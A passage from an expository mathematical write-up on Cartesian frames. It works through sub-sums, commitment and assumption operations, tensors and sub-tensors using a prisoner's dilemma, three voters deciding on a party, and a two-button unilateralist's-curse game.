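| all except "defects" | 2, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 3 |
| all except "cooperates" | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| "cooperates" and "defects" | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| "copies Alice" and "does the opposite" | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

The conditions narrow 16 candidates down to seven, including the prisoner's dilemma, and we need to know what Bob can see to choose among them. In the last frame of the table, Bob's move always depends on Alice's. Defecting is no longer always better for Alice, because if Bob copies her, she gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Although this game is very different from the prisoner's dilemma, committing in it still leaves Alice with the same two frames.

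A subset that fails the conditions may still describe a possible Bob. Suppose we keep only "cooperates" and "copies Alice", which gives the rows (2, 2) and (3, 1). This Bob never defects against an Alice who cooperates, so a commitment to cooperate would guarantee a payoff of 2, whereas the frame we started from allowed for a 0. If we want to model this Bob, the mistake is in the committed frames.

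A sum has extra columns only when the agent would still be uncertain about something in both frames. The driver with three roads, for example, can commit to the two old roads or to the country road. The country road gives 6 in any weather, so its row (6, 6, 6) collapses to a single entry. Pairing three columns with one gives three, so the sum of the collapsed frames is already the three-road frame. It is also their only sub-sum, because deleting any column would remove one kind of weather from the two-road frame.

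If both frames have at least one environment, their sum is always one of their sub-sums. The sum of chess and null has no environments, so the chess frame can't be recovered from it, and chess and null have no sub-sums. The definition therefore excludes the case where offering Rebecca nothing seemed to make her all-powerful.

Garrabrant proves that if we replace C and D with equivalent frames, every sub-sum of the old pair is equivalent to some sub-sum of the new pair. For example, listing Bob's cooperation twice in one of the committed frames would add columns to the sum, but there would still be seven sub-sums if we count equivalent ones as the same.

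*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, another post in the sequence, uses the full sum to define control. It takes the sum of two promise frames, 1_S for the worlds in a set S and another for the worlds outside S. The agent of this sum chooses whether the world is in S, and the environment fixes which world results in each case. An agent controls S exactly when there is a morphism from this sum to the agent's frame.

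For S = {0, 2}, the sum is the four-column matrix above. The morphism from it to Alice's original frame shows that she controls whether her payoff is in {0, 2}, and so whether she cooperates. This test needs the columns that were spurious in the game. With the two-column frame, the test would fail for an Alice whose opponent always copies or always opposes her move, even though she still controls that move.

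A commenter on *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* suggested that the "sub" versions should be considered more basic than the sum and the tensor. At least for sums, one reason to keep the original is that two frames determine their sum completely, while choosing a sub-sum takes information that neither frame contains.

### Additive subagents

The agent of a smaller frame is an additive subagent of a larger frame's agent if the larger frame's agent could become it by making a commitment. This relation has several equivalent definitions, and Alice's game is small enough to compare three of them.

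Under the sub-sum definition, C is an additive subagent of D if there is a frame C′ such that some sub-sum of C and C′ is equivalent to D. Garrabrant calls C′ a brother of C in D. The Alice who is bound to cooperate and the Alice who is bound to defect are brothers in the original game, just as someone who has committed to carrying an umbrella has a brother who committed to leaving it at home. The larger frame has to be specified because the two Alices are brothers in all seven frames in the table.

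**By committing.** C is an additive subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W, such that

- C is equivalent to the frame with options X, environments Z and entries f(x, z);
- D is equivalent to the frame with options Y, environments Z and entries f(y, z).

In the game, Y contains both of Alice's moves, X contains only "cooperate", Z contains Bob's two moves, and f gives Alice's payoff. Because Z is the same in both frames, the smaller agent has fewer options but faces the same environment. Garrabrant and colleagues leave sub-sums out of their paper and use the driver as their example. If she commits to not taking the country road, the three-road frame becomes the two-road frame.

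The **currying definition** uses a frame whose "worlds" are the options of the larger agent. Let D = (B, F, ⋆), and let M = (P, Q, ∘) be a frame over B, so every entry p ∘ q is one of D's options. Feeding these entries into D gives a frame D°(M) with options P, environments Q × F and entries (p ∘ q) ⋆ f. C is an additive subagent of D if it is equivalent to D°(M) for some M with one column. The name comes from currying in mathematics and programming, which turns a function of several arguments into a chain of functions of one argument each.

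When Alice is bound to cooperate, M is a one-by-one matrix whose only entry is "cooperate". D°(M) then has one row and two columns. Its entries are 2 and 0, the payoffs for cooperating when Bob cooperates and when he defects.

The restriction to one column is essential. Suppose M had one row but two columns, with the entries "cooperate" and "defect". D°(M) would then have a single row with the entries 2, 0, 3, 1. This frame describes a bystander who watches somebody else make Alice's move. Deleting rows from Alice's matrix can't produce this frame, because neither of her rows contains all four payoffs. When M has a single column, each option of the smaller agent corresponds to exactly one option of the larger agent. A more general subagent relation, which the choice between baseball and football will illustrate, allows any number of columns.

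The committing and currying definitions agree because a one-column frame over D's options is a list of those options. Feeding the list into D gives a frame with only the listed rows. If an option is listed twice, the result has two identical rows, but it is equivalent to the frame without the duplicate. Conversely, any subset X of D's options can be written as a one-column frame. Garrabrant uses the same one-column construction to prove that two frames are subagents of each of their sub-sums.

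Committing can be described using sub-sums. Let C be the frame with the rows in X, and let C′ be the frame with the remaining rows of Y, both with environments Z. The sum of C and C′ has environments Z × Z. Restricting these to the pairs (z, z) leaves one column for each z, with exactly the entries that z had in the larger frame. The rows in X still form C and the other rows still form C′, so the restricted frame is a sub-sum of C and C′.

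For Alice, the surviving pairs are "Bob cooperates in both cases" and "Bob defects in both cases". The pairs in which Bob copies her or does the opposite have unequal halves, so this construction removes exactly the two spurious columns. This works because the construction starts from the complete game, which already shows which payoffs belong to the same move by Bob.

We can also go from sub-sums back to committing. Every sub-sum of C and C′ lists the rows of both frames over a common set of columns, so we can let Y be all its rows, X the rows from C, and Z the columns.

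An additive subagent is never stronger than the agent it belongs to, but a weaker agent is not always an additive subagent of the stronger one. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the frame whose only entry is 5, so the two-road driver counts as no stronger than an agent who always gets 5. But no commitment by that agent could produce the two-road frame, because it contains a 1 and a 7.

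### Committing and assuming

We can also apply commitment to a frame directly. Given C = (A, E, ·) and a subset B of its options, Commit^B(C) keeps only the rows in B, and Commit^∖B(C) keeps only the rows outside B. Both frames are additive subagents of C, and each is the other's brother.

The corresponding operation on columns is assuming. For a subset F of the environments, Assume^F(C) keeps the columns in F and Assume^∖F(C) keeps the others. Assuming is dual to committing, so we can assume F by transposing the matrix, committing to F and transposing back.

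A commitment leaves the agent no stronger than before, because there is a morphism from Commit^B(C) to C. An assumption leaves her no weaker, because there is a morphism from C to Assume^F(C).

A commitment can't make Alice stronger. People often commit themselves to influence others, but the operation leaves the columns unchanged, so it does not represent any influence on Bob. To include that influence, we can start from the four-column frame, where Bob sees what Alice has done, and assume that he copies her. This leaves one column, which gives her 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Because of the assumption about Bob, she can now secure the 2 by committing to cooperate.

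Splitting a frame by assumptions and putting it back together can also produce too much. Take Alice's original game and assume that Bob cooperates, which leaves a column with the payoffs 2 and 3. Then assume instead that he defects, which leaves 0 and 1. The product of these two frames has four rows:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| always defect | 3 | 1 |
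| copy Bob | 2 | 1 |
| do the opposite of Bob | 3 | 0 |

This time Alice can see Bob's move. She doesn't have the two additional rows in the real game, just as Bob didn't have the two additional columns.

### Committing to a fact and assuming a fact

A subset of rows belongs to one particular frame, so "commit to B" is not an instruction that we can apply to every frame over W. A set of worlds is more portable. For a set S of worlds, the definitions are:

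- Commit^S(C) keeps the rows that lie entirely in S.
- Commit^∖S(C) keeps all the other rows.
- Assume^S(C) keeps the columns that lie entirely in S.
- Assume^∖S(C) keeps all the other columns.

Let S = {2, 3}, the payoffs Alice can get when Bob cooperates. If we assume S, only the column "Bob cooperates" remains. Committing to S removes both of Alice's rows, because each contains a payoff outside S. The resulting frame has two empty columns and collapses to the frame 0. Committing outside S removes only rows that lie entirely in S, and there are none, so both rows stay.

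Assuming and committing behave so differently here because Bob alone determines whether S holds. Each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, while every row crosses the boundary. For {0, 2}, the payoffs Alice can get by cooperating, the roles are reversed. Other sets divide the matrix in other ways:

| Set S | What S means | Commit to S | Commit outside S | Assume S | Assume outside S |
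|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | Alice cooperates | cooperate | defect | no column | both columns |
| {2, 3} | Bob cooperates | no row | both rows | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| {1, 2, 3} | Alice avoids her worst payoff | defect | cooperate | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| {0, 3} | the two moves differ | no row | both rows | no column | both columns |

Commit^S(C) has at least one row exactly when the agent can ensure S. Alice can't ensure that Bob will cooperate, so she can't commit to it.

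An agent who commits outside S gives up only the options that guarantee S. In every option she keeps, the environment could still prevent S. This is a weaker requirement than committing to the complement of S. For S = {2, 3}, the complement is {0, 1}, and Alice can't guarantee that either, so committing to it would again leave her with no rows.

This second form is useful, for example, when the driver wants to commit to the seaside road, whose outcomes are 1, 5 and 7. Committing to {1, 5, 7} also keeps the highway, which always gives 5. Committing outside {5, 6} works because it removes only the highway and the country road.

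Applying any of these four operations a second time with the same S changes nothing, but the order of different operations can matter. If Alice first assumes {2, 3} and then commits to {2}, she keeps the option of cooperating and gets a payoff of 2. If she commits to {2} first, she loses every row, because no row guarantees a payoff of 2 when Bob might defect. A later assumption can't bring those rows back. If we specify the rows and columns directly, the order makes no difference.

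### The meteor

An assumption can restore control to an agent who seems to have none. The agent in the last umbrella example can see the weather but might be ruled out by a meteor:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry umbrella | ur | us | m |
| never carry umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| carry it only in rain | ur | ns | m |
| carry it only in sun | nr | us | m |

She controls nothing, because m appears in every row. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that she will carry an umbrella unless the meteor strikes, but she can't prevent that set. An unlikely event that nobody can influence is enough to remove all her control, even over whether she carries an umbrella.

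Assuming outside {m} deletes the meteor column and leaves the frame of an ordinary person who can see the weather. Among the four remaining worlds, she controls four sets: {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, which determine whether she carries the umbrella, and {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, which determine whether her carrying it matches the weather. No commitment could have done this, because every row she kept would still contain m.

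Unlike Alice's game, this frame can be split by assumptions and put back together without gaining any plans, because it is the product of the meteor-free frame and one that contains only m. The agent counts as able to observe whether the meteor strikes, but only because she has nothing to decide if it does.

Saying the agent is in control "assuming there is no meteor" matches how people usually talk about control, but it makes the choice of assumption important. A narrow enough assumption gives control to anyone whose options ever lead to different worlds. In the full prisoner's dilemma, Alice controls only {0, 2} and its complement {1, 3}. If she assumes that Bob cooperates, she also controls whether her payoff is exactly 3. But that assumption settles Bob's choice, which is what makes the game difficult for her, while assuming there is no meteor doesn't change the agent's decision about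 the umbrella.

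## Two of three voters as a team

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob's moves are columns of Alice's frame. If Alice and Bob acted as a single agent, his moves would have to be part of the agent's options, along with hers, instead of part of the environment. The tensor forms such a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* introduces it with an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote simultaneously for or against having a party.

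A world in this example is a full record of the votes, written as the initials of everyone who votes for the party. There are eight records: ε (nobody votes for it), J, K, L, JK, JL, KL and JKL. Jack's frame has a row for each of his votes and a column for each way the other two might vote. The column headings list who else votes for the party:

| Jack | neither | Kate only | Luke only | Kate and Luke |
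|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| against | ε | K | L | KL |

Kate's frame has the same pattern:

| Kate | neither | Jack only | Luke only | Jack and Luke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | K | JK | KL | JKL |
| against | ε | J | L | JL |

Luke's frame also has two rows and four columns. If Jack and Kate form a team, only Luke remains outside it, so the team's frame should have four rows, one for each pair of their votes, and two columns, one for each of Luke's votes. This matrix is the transpose of Luke's frame. Because we know the answer in advance, the vote is a good test of the tensor, which is computed from only Jack's and Kate's frames.

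### The environment of a team

Each of the team's options specifies how Jack votes and how Kate votes. We can't reuse Jack's columns as the team's environments, because a column such as "Kate only" fixes Kate's vote, which the team now chooses.

Once Kate has voted, whatever lies outside the team must determine which of his columns Jack faces. An environment of the team therefore contains a function h from Kate's options to Jack's columns. The same holds for Kate, so the environment also contains a function g from Jack's options to Kate's columns. Because both functions describe the same surroundings, they must lead to the same world for any pair of votes.

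In general, let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. The tensor C ⊗ D has the options A × B. Its environments are all the pairs of functions (g, h), with g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

The option (a, b) and the environment (g, h) produce the world on either side of this equation.

These pairs are exactly the morphisms from C to D\*. The dual D\* has the options F and the environments B, so g maps options forward, h maps environments back, and the equation is the usual condition on a morphism. This also fits the reading of morphisms as comparisons of strength. A morphism from Jack's frame to D\* means that Kate's environment, which is the agent of D\*, is at least as strong as Jack, as it should be if Jack is part of that environment.

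Others who use these matrices build the tensor in the same way. *Chu construction*, an entry in the category theory wiki nLab, describes the environments as a pullback, which for sets means the pairs of functions that agree. *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) gives the definition above for entries from any set. It then restricts the entries to 0 and 1 and shows that proofs in a part of linear logic correspond one to one with certain uniform transformations between such matrices.

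### Filling a grid

We can find the team's environments more visually by writing each one as a grid, with Jack's options down the side and Kate's along the top. Each cell holds the world that the environment assigns to that pair of votes. Each column of the grid must be a column of Jack's frame, and each row, read left to right, must be a column of Kate's frame.

This makes the grid a kind of crossword, an image that comes from Pratt. *On Vaughan Pratt's crossword problem* (Bergman and Nielsen, 2015) uses it to define the tensor of frames without duplicate columns. One list gives the words that may run down, and the other gives those that may run across. Because the frames have no duplicate columns, every word identifies the column it came from, so each filled grid corresponds to exactly one pair (g, h).

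For Jack and Kate, the two lists are:

- down, from Jack's frame: (J, ε), (JK, K), (JL, L), (JKL, KL)
- across, from Kate's frame: (K, ε), (JK, J), (KL, L), (JKL, JL)

The top left cell, where both vote for the party, starts a word in each direction. Only JK and JKL can start both. Suppose the entry is JK. The word going down must then be (JK, K), and the word going across must be (JK, J). The lower row now starts with K, so it must be (K, ε), and the remaining cell is ε. The second word going down is (J, ε), which is on Jack's list, so the grid is complete:

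| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| Jack for | JK | J |
| Jack against | K | ε |

If the top left entry is JKL, the same reasoning gives the same grid with an L added to every record. There are no other solutions.

In terms of functions, g has to pick one of four columns for each of two votes, which it can do in 4² = 16 ways, and so does h. Of the 256 pairs, only two are morphisms. The team's frame is therefore:

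| Jack and Kate | first grid | second grid |
|---|---|---|
| both for | JK | JKL |
| only Jack for | J | JL |
| only Kate for | K | KL |
| both against | ε | L |

In the first column Luke votes against the party, and in the second he votes for it. The matrix is Luke's frame transposed, as we expected. The definition of the tensor doesn't refer to Luke, but his two votes appear because the records contain enough detail to show which columns of Jack's and Kate's frames belong together.

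The pair has four options, although each member has only two. Garrabrant and colleagues use this feature to distinguish their approach from social choice theory. Arrow's theorem, for example, concerns whether individuals' preferences can be combined into a reasonable group preference over the same alternatives. A team of frames combines actions instead of preferences, and the team's actions can differ from those of any member.

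### Party or no party

People who vote on a party may care only about whether it happens. Suppose that the majority decides, and replace each record by 1 if it contains at least two initials and by 0 otherwise. Jack's frame becomes:

| Jack | neither | Kate only | Luke only | Kate and Luke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| against | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns are now duplicates. Garrabrant proves that the tensor respects biextensional equivalence, so we can merge these columns before we form the team. Jack's frame then has three columns: (0, 0), where there is no party whatever he does; (1, 0), where his vote decides; and (1, 1), where there is a party whatever he does. Kate's frame has the same three columns.

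The only word missing from these lists is (0, 1), which would mean that a vote for the party prevents it. A grid is therefore a valid environment exactly when changing one person's vote from "against" to "for" never cancels the party. Mathematicians call a yes/no function with this property monotone. There are 16 ways to fill four cells with zeros and ones, and six of them are monotone. In the following table, each line is one column of the tensor:

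| What the party requires | both for | only Jack for | only Kate for | both against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it never happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both votes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kate's vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jack's vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| at least one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| nothing, it always happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we hadn't merged the duplicates first, 18 of the 256 pairs of functions would have been morphisms, but they would still have produced only these six columns.

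The real team faces just two of the six columns. The party needs both of the other votes if Luke votes against it, and only one of them if he votes for it. We get the same two columns if we take the team's frame from earlier and replace the records with zeros and ones. So the result depends on whether we form the team before or after we discard the detail.

Merging duplicates can't remove the difference. As *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* points out, the tensor has a column in which there is no party whatever the pair does, while the real team has no constant column. The tensor's extra columns therefore prevent the pair from guaranteeing a party, even though two votes are enough to do so under majority rule.

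### A coin and a dictator

Garrabrant describes a voting rule under which the other four columns can occur too. After the three have voted, someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, the majority decides as before. If it lands tails, one of the three voters is chosen at random as dictator, and that person's vote alone decides whether the party happens.

From the pair's point of view, the environment now consists of Luke's vote and one of four methods of decision: majority rule, or Jack, Kate or Luke as dictator. That makes eight combinations. Luke's vote is irrelevant when Jack or Kate is the dictator, so the eight reduce to six columns:

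| What the party requires | How this arises with the coin |
|---|---|
| it never happens | Luke is dictator and votes against |
| both votes | the majority decides and Luke votes against |
| Kate's vote | Kate is dictator |
| Jack's vote | Jack is dictator |
| at least one vote | the majority decides and Luke votes for |
| nothing, it always happens | Luke is dictator and votes for |

For this rule, the six-column tensor is the correct description of Jack and Kate as a team.

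Yet Jack's frame is the same under both rules once we record only whether there is a party. He might have no influence, either because somebody else is dictator (with the coin) or because the other two agree (without it). Under either rule he faces the columns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and so does Kate. An operation that takes only their two frames as input therefore could not return two columns for one rule and six for the other.

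The tensor includes every column that is compatible with both frames, so it includes one in which Jack is dictator, even if the voting rule excludes it. In that case the column is a spurious environment, like the Bob who copies a move he can't see. The remedy is again to delete such columns, which leads to the sub-tensor.

### How much detail is enough

The result of a tensor therefore depends on how finely W distinguishes between worlds. Making worlds coarser can add environments to a team but can't remove any, except by turning some of them into duplicates. If we replace every entry in a valid grid of detailed worlds with its coarser version, all the words going down and across are still on the equally coarsened lists, so every column of the real team remains.

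W doesn't have to be as detailed as possible, because the number of worlds isn't what matters. Suppose that a world records only how many people vote for the party: 0, 1, 2 or 3. Jack's vote for the party always adds one to the count, so the columns of his frame are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Kate's are the same. If the top left cell of the grid contains x, then the two cells next to it contain x − 1 and the last cell contains x − 2. Only x = 2 and x = 3 keep all the entries on the lists, so there are two grids, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor is therefore correct, even though the tally doesn't record who voted for the party.

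Now suppose that a world records how Jack and Kate vote and whether there is a party. There are six such worlds, because under majority rule the party always happens if both vote for it and never happens if neither does. If just one of the two votes for it, the frames allow either outcome. The outcome when that voter is Jack doesn't constrain the outcome when it is Kate, so there are four grids. Two of them are spurious, because one makes Jack a dictator and the other makes Kate one.

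| What a world records | Worlds | Columns in the tensor | Columns for the real team |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three votes | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Jack's vote, Kate's vote and whether there is a party | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| the number of votes for the party | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| whether there is a party | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The counts leave out duplicate columns. The four-world description does better than the six-world one here because the tally reflects Luke's vote in every cell. The tally for one pair of votes by Jack and Kate therefore determines Luke's vote and the rest of the grid. In the six-world description, the cells where Jack and Kate agree don't reflect Luke's vote. Each of the two cells where they disagree reflects a vote by Luke, but those two votes need not match.

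The tally also shows that the tensor of two frames without duplicate rows can have duplicate rows, a point Barr (1999) makes about these matrices in general. Jack and Kate each have the rows (1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 2) in the tally frame. In the team's frame, "only Jack for" and "only Kate for" both give the row (1, 2), so the pair's four options give only three distinct rows.

### When two agents overlap

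The tensor requires every option of one agent to be compatible with every option of the other. Two agents who share a decision don't meet this requirement, because their choices could contradict each other. For such cases, Garrabrant shows that C ⊗ D has no environments if the agent of C can ensure some set S and the agent of D can ensure its complement.

To prove it, let a be a row of C that lies entirely in S, and let b be a row of D that lies entirely outside S. Suppose the tensor had an environment (g, h). Then a · h(b) is an entry of row a, so it is in S, and b ⋆ g(a) is an entry of row b, so it is not in S. But the definition of the tensor requires these two worlds to be the same, so no such environment exists.

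The tensor still has at least one row, for the option (a, b), so it is equivalent to ⊤, the frame with no environments, in which the agent can ensure every set. We should read this as a sign that the two frames don't describe separate agents, not as a sign of great power.

An agent who controls some set S can't be its own teammate, because one copy could ensure S while the other ensures its complement. With full vote records, Jack controls whether he votes for the party. If we tensor his frame with itself, one copy could vote for the party and the other against it, but no record contains both votes. The same conflict arises if Jack tries to join the team he and Kate have already formed, because that team can also determine his vote.

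The result doesn't detect every overlap. When worlds record only whether there is a party, Jack controls nothing, because each of his rows contains both a 0 and a 1. His frame is then identical to Kate's, so the tensor of Jack with himself is the same six-column matrix as the tensor of Jack with Kate. A frame doesn't record whose it is, so if neither copy controls anything, the tensor is the same as it would be for two separate people in the same position.

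Whether this does any harm depends on the diagonal of the crossword, which holds the outcomes when both copies make the same choice. Pratt studied lists of words for which the diagonal of every valid crossword is also on the list. Bergman and Nielsen explain that this condition holds exactly when sending each option a to the pair (a, a) gives a morphism from a frame to its tensor with itself. Jack's party frame meets the condition, because the diagonals of the six grids are (0, 0), (1, 0) four times and (1, 1), the three columns he started with. So if his two copies commit to voting the same way, we get the single Jack back.

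The tally frame fails the condition because its two grids have the diagonals (2, 0) and (3, 1), and neither is a column of Jack's frame. Two copies of Jack who vote alike change the count by two, so Jack has two votes in the tensor.

A team can have no environments even when neither agent can ensure anything that the other can prevent. Suppose one person picks one of three doors, and exactly one door wins. Her frame has the columns (win, lose, lose), (lose, win, lose) and (lose, lose, win). A second person can press a switch that always reverses the result, so his frame has the columns (win, lose) and (lose, win). Neither can guarantee a win or a loss. But if exactly one door wins with the switch off, then two doors win with it on, which her frame doesn't allow. The two frames can't both correctly describe the same game, so there is no valid grid. An empty tensor shows that something is wrong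 with the pair of descriptions, and an overlap between the agents is only one possible cause.

### Larger teams and powerless members

The tensor has four algebraic properties that make it behave as a team should. One is commutativity. The definition treats both members alike, so C ⊗ D and D ⊗ C are the same up to the names of rows and columns. A tensor therefore can't represent a difference in rank between the members, such as that between a leader and a follower.

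The tensor product is also associative, so a team of three doesn't depend on who joined first. Garrabrant proves this by constructing a three-member frame that treats all members alike. Each environment in this frame consists of three functions, one per member, that assign the member an environment for every pair of options the other two might choose. Whatever options the three members choose, all three functions must lead to the same world. This is like filling in a crossword whose words run in three directions instead of two.

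With full vote records, there is only one way to fill the box for Jack, Kate and Luke, so their joint frame has a single column. It has eight rows, each containing a different record. This is the frame ⊥ over the eight worlds, whose agent chooses the world. This result is correct because nobody outside the team has a vote.

When worlds record only whether there is a party, the same calculation is less accurate than it was for two voters. The box can then contain any of the 20 monotone functions of three votes, while the real team of three faces only majority rule. So adding members doesn't make a team's surroundings more definite if the worlds leave out how the members' choices fit together.

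The identity for the tensor is 1, the bystander's frame, which has one option and a column for each world. A team gains nothing from a member who can only watch. In the crossword for Jack and a bystander, the only word going down can be any column of Jack's frame. Each word going across is a single world, and the bystander's list contains every world, so the grids are Jack's own columns.

If we replace the bystander with the promise frame 1_S, only worlds in S may appear in the grid, so Jack keeps only the columns that lie entirely in S. Teaming up with an agent who has no power but comes with a promise that S holds is therefore the same operation as assuming S. For example, if S contains the four records in which Luke votes for the party, Jack keeps the columns "Luke only" and "Kate and Luke".

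The frame 0 changes nothing in a sum, but a team that includes it has no options. Each team option is a pair, with one option from each member, and the agent of 0 has none to contribute. No pair can be formed, and C ⊗ 0 is equal to 0 up to names. By contrast, a member who can only watch doesn't reduce what the team can do.

The last property, which the supervisor with a choice of two drilling robots has already illustrated, is that the tensor distributes over the sum:

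C ⊗ (D ⊕ E) ≅ (C ⊗ D) ⊕ (C ⊗ E),

where ≅ means equal up to the names of rows and columns. The options match because pairing a with an option from either D or E gives the same pairs in both cases. The environments match because of the universal property of the sum: a morphism from D ⊕ E to C\* amounts to one morphism from D and one from E.

Suppose somebody can cast either Kate's vote or Luke's, but not both, and whichever of the two isn't replaced votes independently. With full records, this person's frame is the sum of Kate's and Luke's frames, which has four rows and 4 × 4 = 16 columns. If Jack joins, the team has eight rows but only four columns. Each column fixes how Luke votes if the team casts Kate's vote, and how Kate votes if the team casts Luke's. Forming the two possible teams first gives two frames with four rows and two columns each, and their sum is the same eight-by-four matrix.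 Most of the 16 columns disappear when Jack joins because they differ only in how he votes, which the team now chooses.

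## Two people who can each press the button

The two voters' frames were the same under two different voting rules, so their tensor had columns that suited only one of the rules. Garrabrant uses a smaller game to work out which of these columns we may delete. In this game, two people, here called Alice and Bob, each have a button that destroys the Earth. He calls it a unilateralist's curse game, a name for situations in which any member of a group can impose a result on everyone.

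There are two worlds: 0 if the Earth is lost and 1 if it survives. Alice's frame is:

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 |
| do not press | 0 | 1 |

Bob's frame is the same with the names exchanged. Each of them can ensure {0}. Neither can ensure {1}, because the other might press.

If nobody else has a button, the two of them together face no uncertainty at all, and their frame as a team has a single column:

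| Alice and Bob | |
|---|---|
| both press | 0 |
| only Alice presses | 0 |
| only Bob presses | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 |

As a team, they can ensure {1} by pressing neither button. The first three rows are duplicates, and merging them gives the frame ⊥ over the two worlds, in which the agent chooses the world.

### A world lost whatever the pair does

The tensor doesn't return this column alone. In the crossword for Alice and Bob, both lists contain the words (0, 0) and (0, 1). Every word starts with 0, so the top row and the left column of the grid must consist of zeros. Only the bottom right cell, where neither presses, is free. It can hold a 1 or a 0, which gives two grids and therefore two columns:

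| Alice ⊗ Bob | up to the pair | lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| both press | 0 | 0 |
| only Alice presses | 0 | 0 |
| only Bob presses | 0 | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 | 0 |

In the column "lost anyway", the Earth is lost even if neither Alice nor Bob presses their button. This environment is spurious if there are only two buttons. But Garrabrant points out that the same tensor would be correct if a third person, Charlie, also had a button. "Lost anyway" would then be the column in which he presses it.

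Charlie's button makes no difference to Alice's frame. Bob and Charlie have four combinations of moves. Three of these include a press and give the column (0, 0), and the fourth gives (0, 1). Merging the duplicate columns leaves the matrix Alice had when Bob was the only other player.

The extra column removes everything the pair gained by working together. After merging, the tensor has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which is Alice's frame with its columns in the opposite order. So in the tensor, a team of two is exactly as powerful as one person, and the same holds for a team of three or ten, by the same calculation. Ten people who agree not to press their buttons are no safer from Charlie than one person is, so this result is correct as long as someone outside the team has a button, but wrong once everyone with a button has joined.

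### Deleting columns but keeping the members

The sub-tensor deletes columns from a tensor as the sub-sum does from a sum. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A sub-tensor of C and D has all the options of the tensor, A × B, and a subset X of its environments, with the same entries as before. Writing (a, b) • x for the entry in row (a, b) and column x, it must meet two conditions:

- The frame with options A, environments B × X and entries (a, b) • x is equivalent to C.
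- The frame with options B, environments A × X and entries (a, b) • x is equivalent to D.

C ⊠ D is the set of all such frames.

If we move Bob from the team back into the environment, we must get Alice's frame, and if we move Alice back instead, we must get Bob's. To recover a frame from a sub-sum, we delete the other frame's rows. Here we can't delete Bob's moves, because he still acts when we consider Alice alone. They become part of her columns, so each column of her recovered frame combines one of Bob's moves with one column of the team's frame.

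The tensor of Alice and Bob has two columns, so there are four subsets to test:

| Columns kept | Columns of Alice's recovered frame | Sub-tensor? |
|---|---|---|
| "up to the pair" | (0, 0), (0, 1) | yes |
| both | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) | yes |
| "lost anyway" | (0, 0), (0, 0) | no |
| neither | none | no |

Bob's recovered frames are the same as Alice's, so we only need to check hers. If we keep both columns, her recovered frame has four columns, three of them identical, and merging those three returns her original frame. If we keep only "lost anyway", her recovered frame is all zeros, although her original frame includes a world in which the Earth survives. If we keep no columns, her recovered frame is equivalent to ⊤. The set C ⊠ D therefore has exactly two elements: the true frame for two people with buttons, and the tensor, which fits a game with three people.

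The crossword gives a quicker way to run this test. An environment of the tensor is a pair of functions (g, h), and moving Bob back into the environment turns his move b and this pair into Alice's column h(b), which she already had. The recovered frame can therefore lack some of her columns, but it can't contain new ones. So for finite frames without duplicate columns, a selection of grids is a sub-tensor exactly when every word on both lists appears in at least one selected grid. In the button game, the word (0, 1) appears only in the grid for "up to the pair", so we have to keep that grid. That grid also contains the word (0, 0), so the other grid is optional.

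Garrabrant proves that replacing the members' frames with equivalent ones leaves the sub-tensors the same up to equivalence, as it does the sub-sums. It is therefore safe to merge duplicates before running the test.

### Pairs that can't form a team

The sum of two frames with environments is always a sub-sum of them, but their tensor need not be a sub-tensor. One example is the voter Jack paired with a powerless agent who comes with a promise that Luke votes for the party. Their tensor keeps two of Jack's four columns. The powerless agent has only one option, so moving it back into the environment can't restore the other two, and the tensor is not a sub-tensor.

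Moving a member across the boundary rearranges the entries of a matrix without adding or removing worlds, so Alice's frame, Bob's frame and the team's frame must all contain the same worlds. The promise about Luke excludes worlds that appear in Jack's frame, so the two have no sub-tensor. Combining them adds an assumption about Luke, but it doesn't give Jack a teammate.

There also can't be a sub-tensor, because the tensor has no environments. Garrabrant notes that this happens whenever both matrices have entries but there is no morphism from C to D\*. If there are no valid grids, no selection of them can contain the words on the lists.

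Suppose we decide that Alice and Bob have the only two buttons, and delete the column "lost anyway". If Charlie also has a button, he can't join them. The pair can ensure {1} and Charlie can ensure {0}, so the tensor has no environments. The set of sub-tensors is therefore empty, as it should be, because a third button contradicts the assumption that Alice and Bob have the only two. If we had kept both columns, Charlie could join, and we would then face the same choice about a fourth person.

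For finite frames, a tensor fails to be a sub-tensor only if there are no sub-tensors, because a word missing from the full set of grids is also missing from every selection of them. For teams, such failures support the commenter on Garrabrant's post who considered the "sub" versions more basic. The tensor of Jack and the promise about Luke is an ordinary two-by-two matrix, and we find out that the pair is not a team only when we try to recover the members.

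### Members and sisters

Sub-tensors let us define membership in a team. C is a **multiplicative subagent** of D if there is a frame C′ such that some sub-tensor of C and C′ is equivalent to D. C′ is called a sister of C in D, just as two frames that combine in a sub-sum are called brothers. Alice and Bob are sisters in both the one-column frame and the two-column frame, so here too we have to specify the larger frame.

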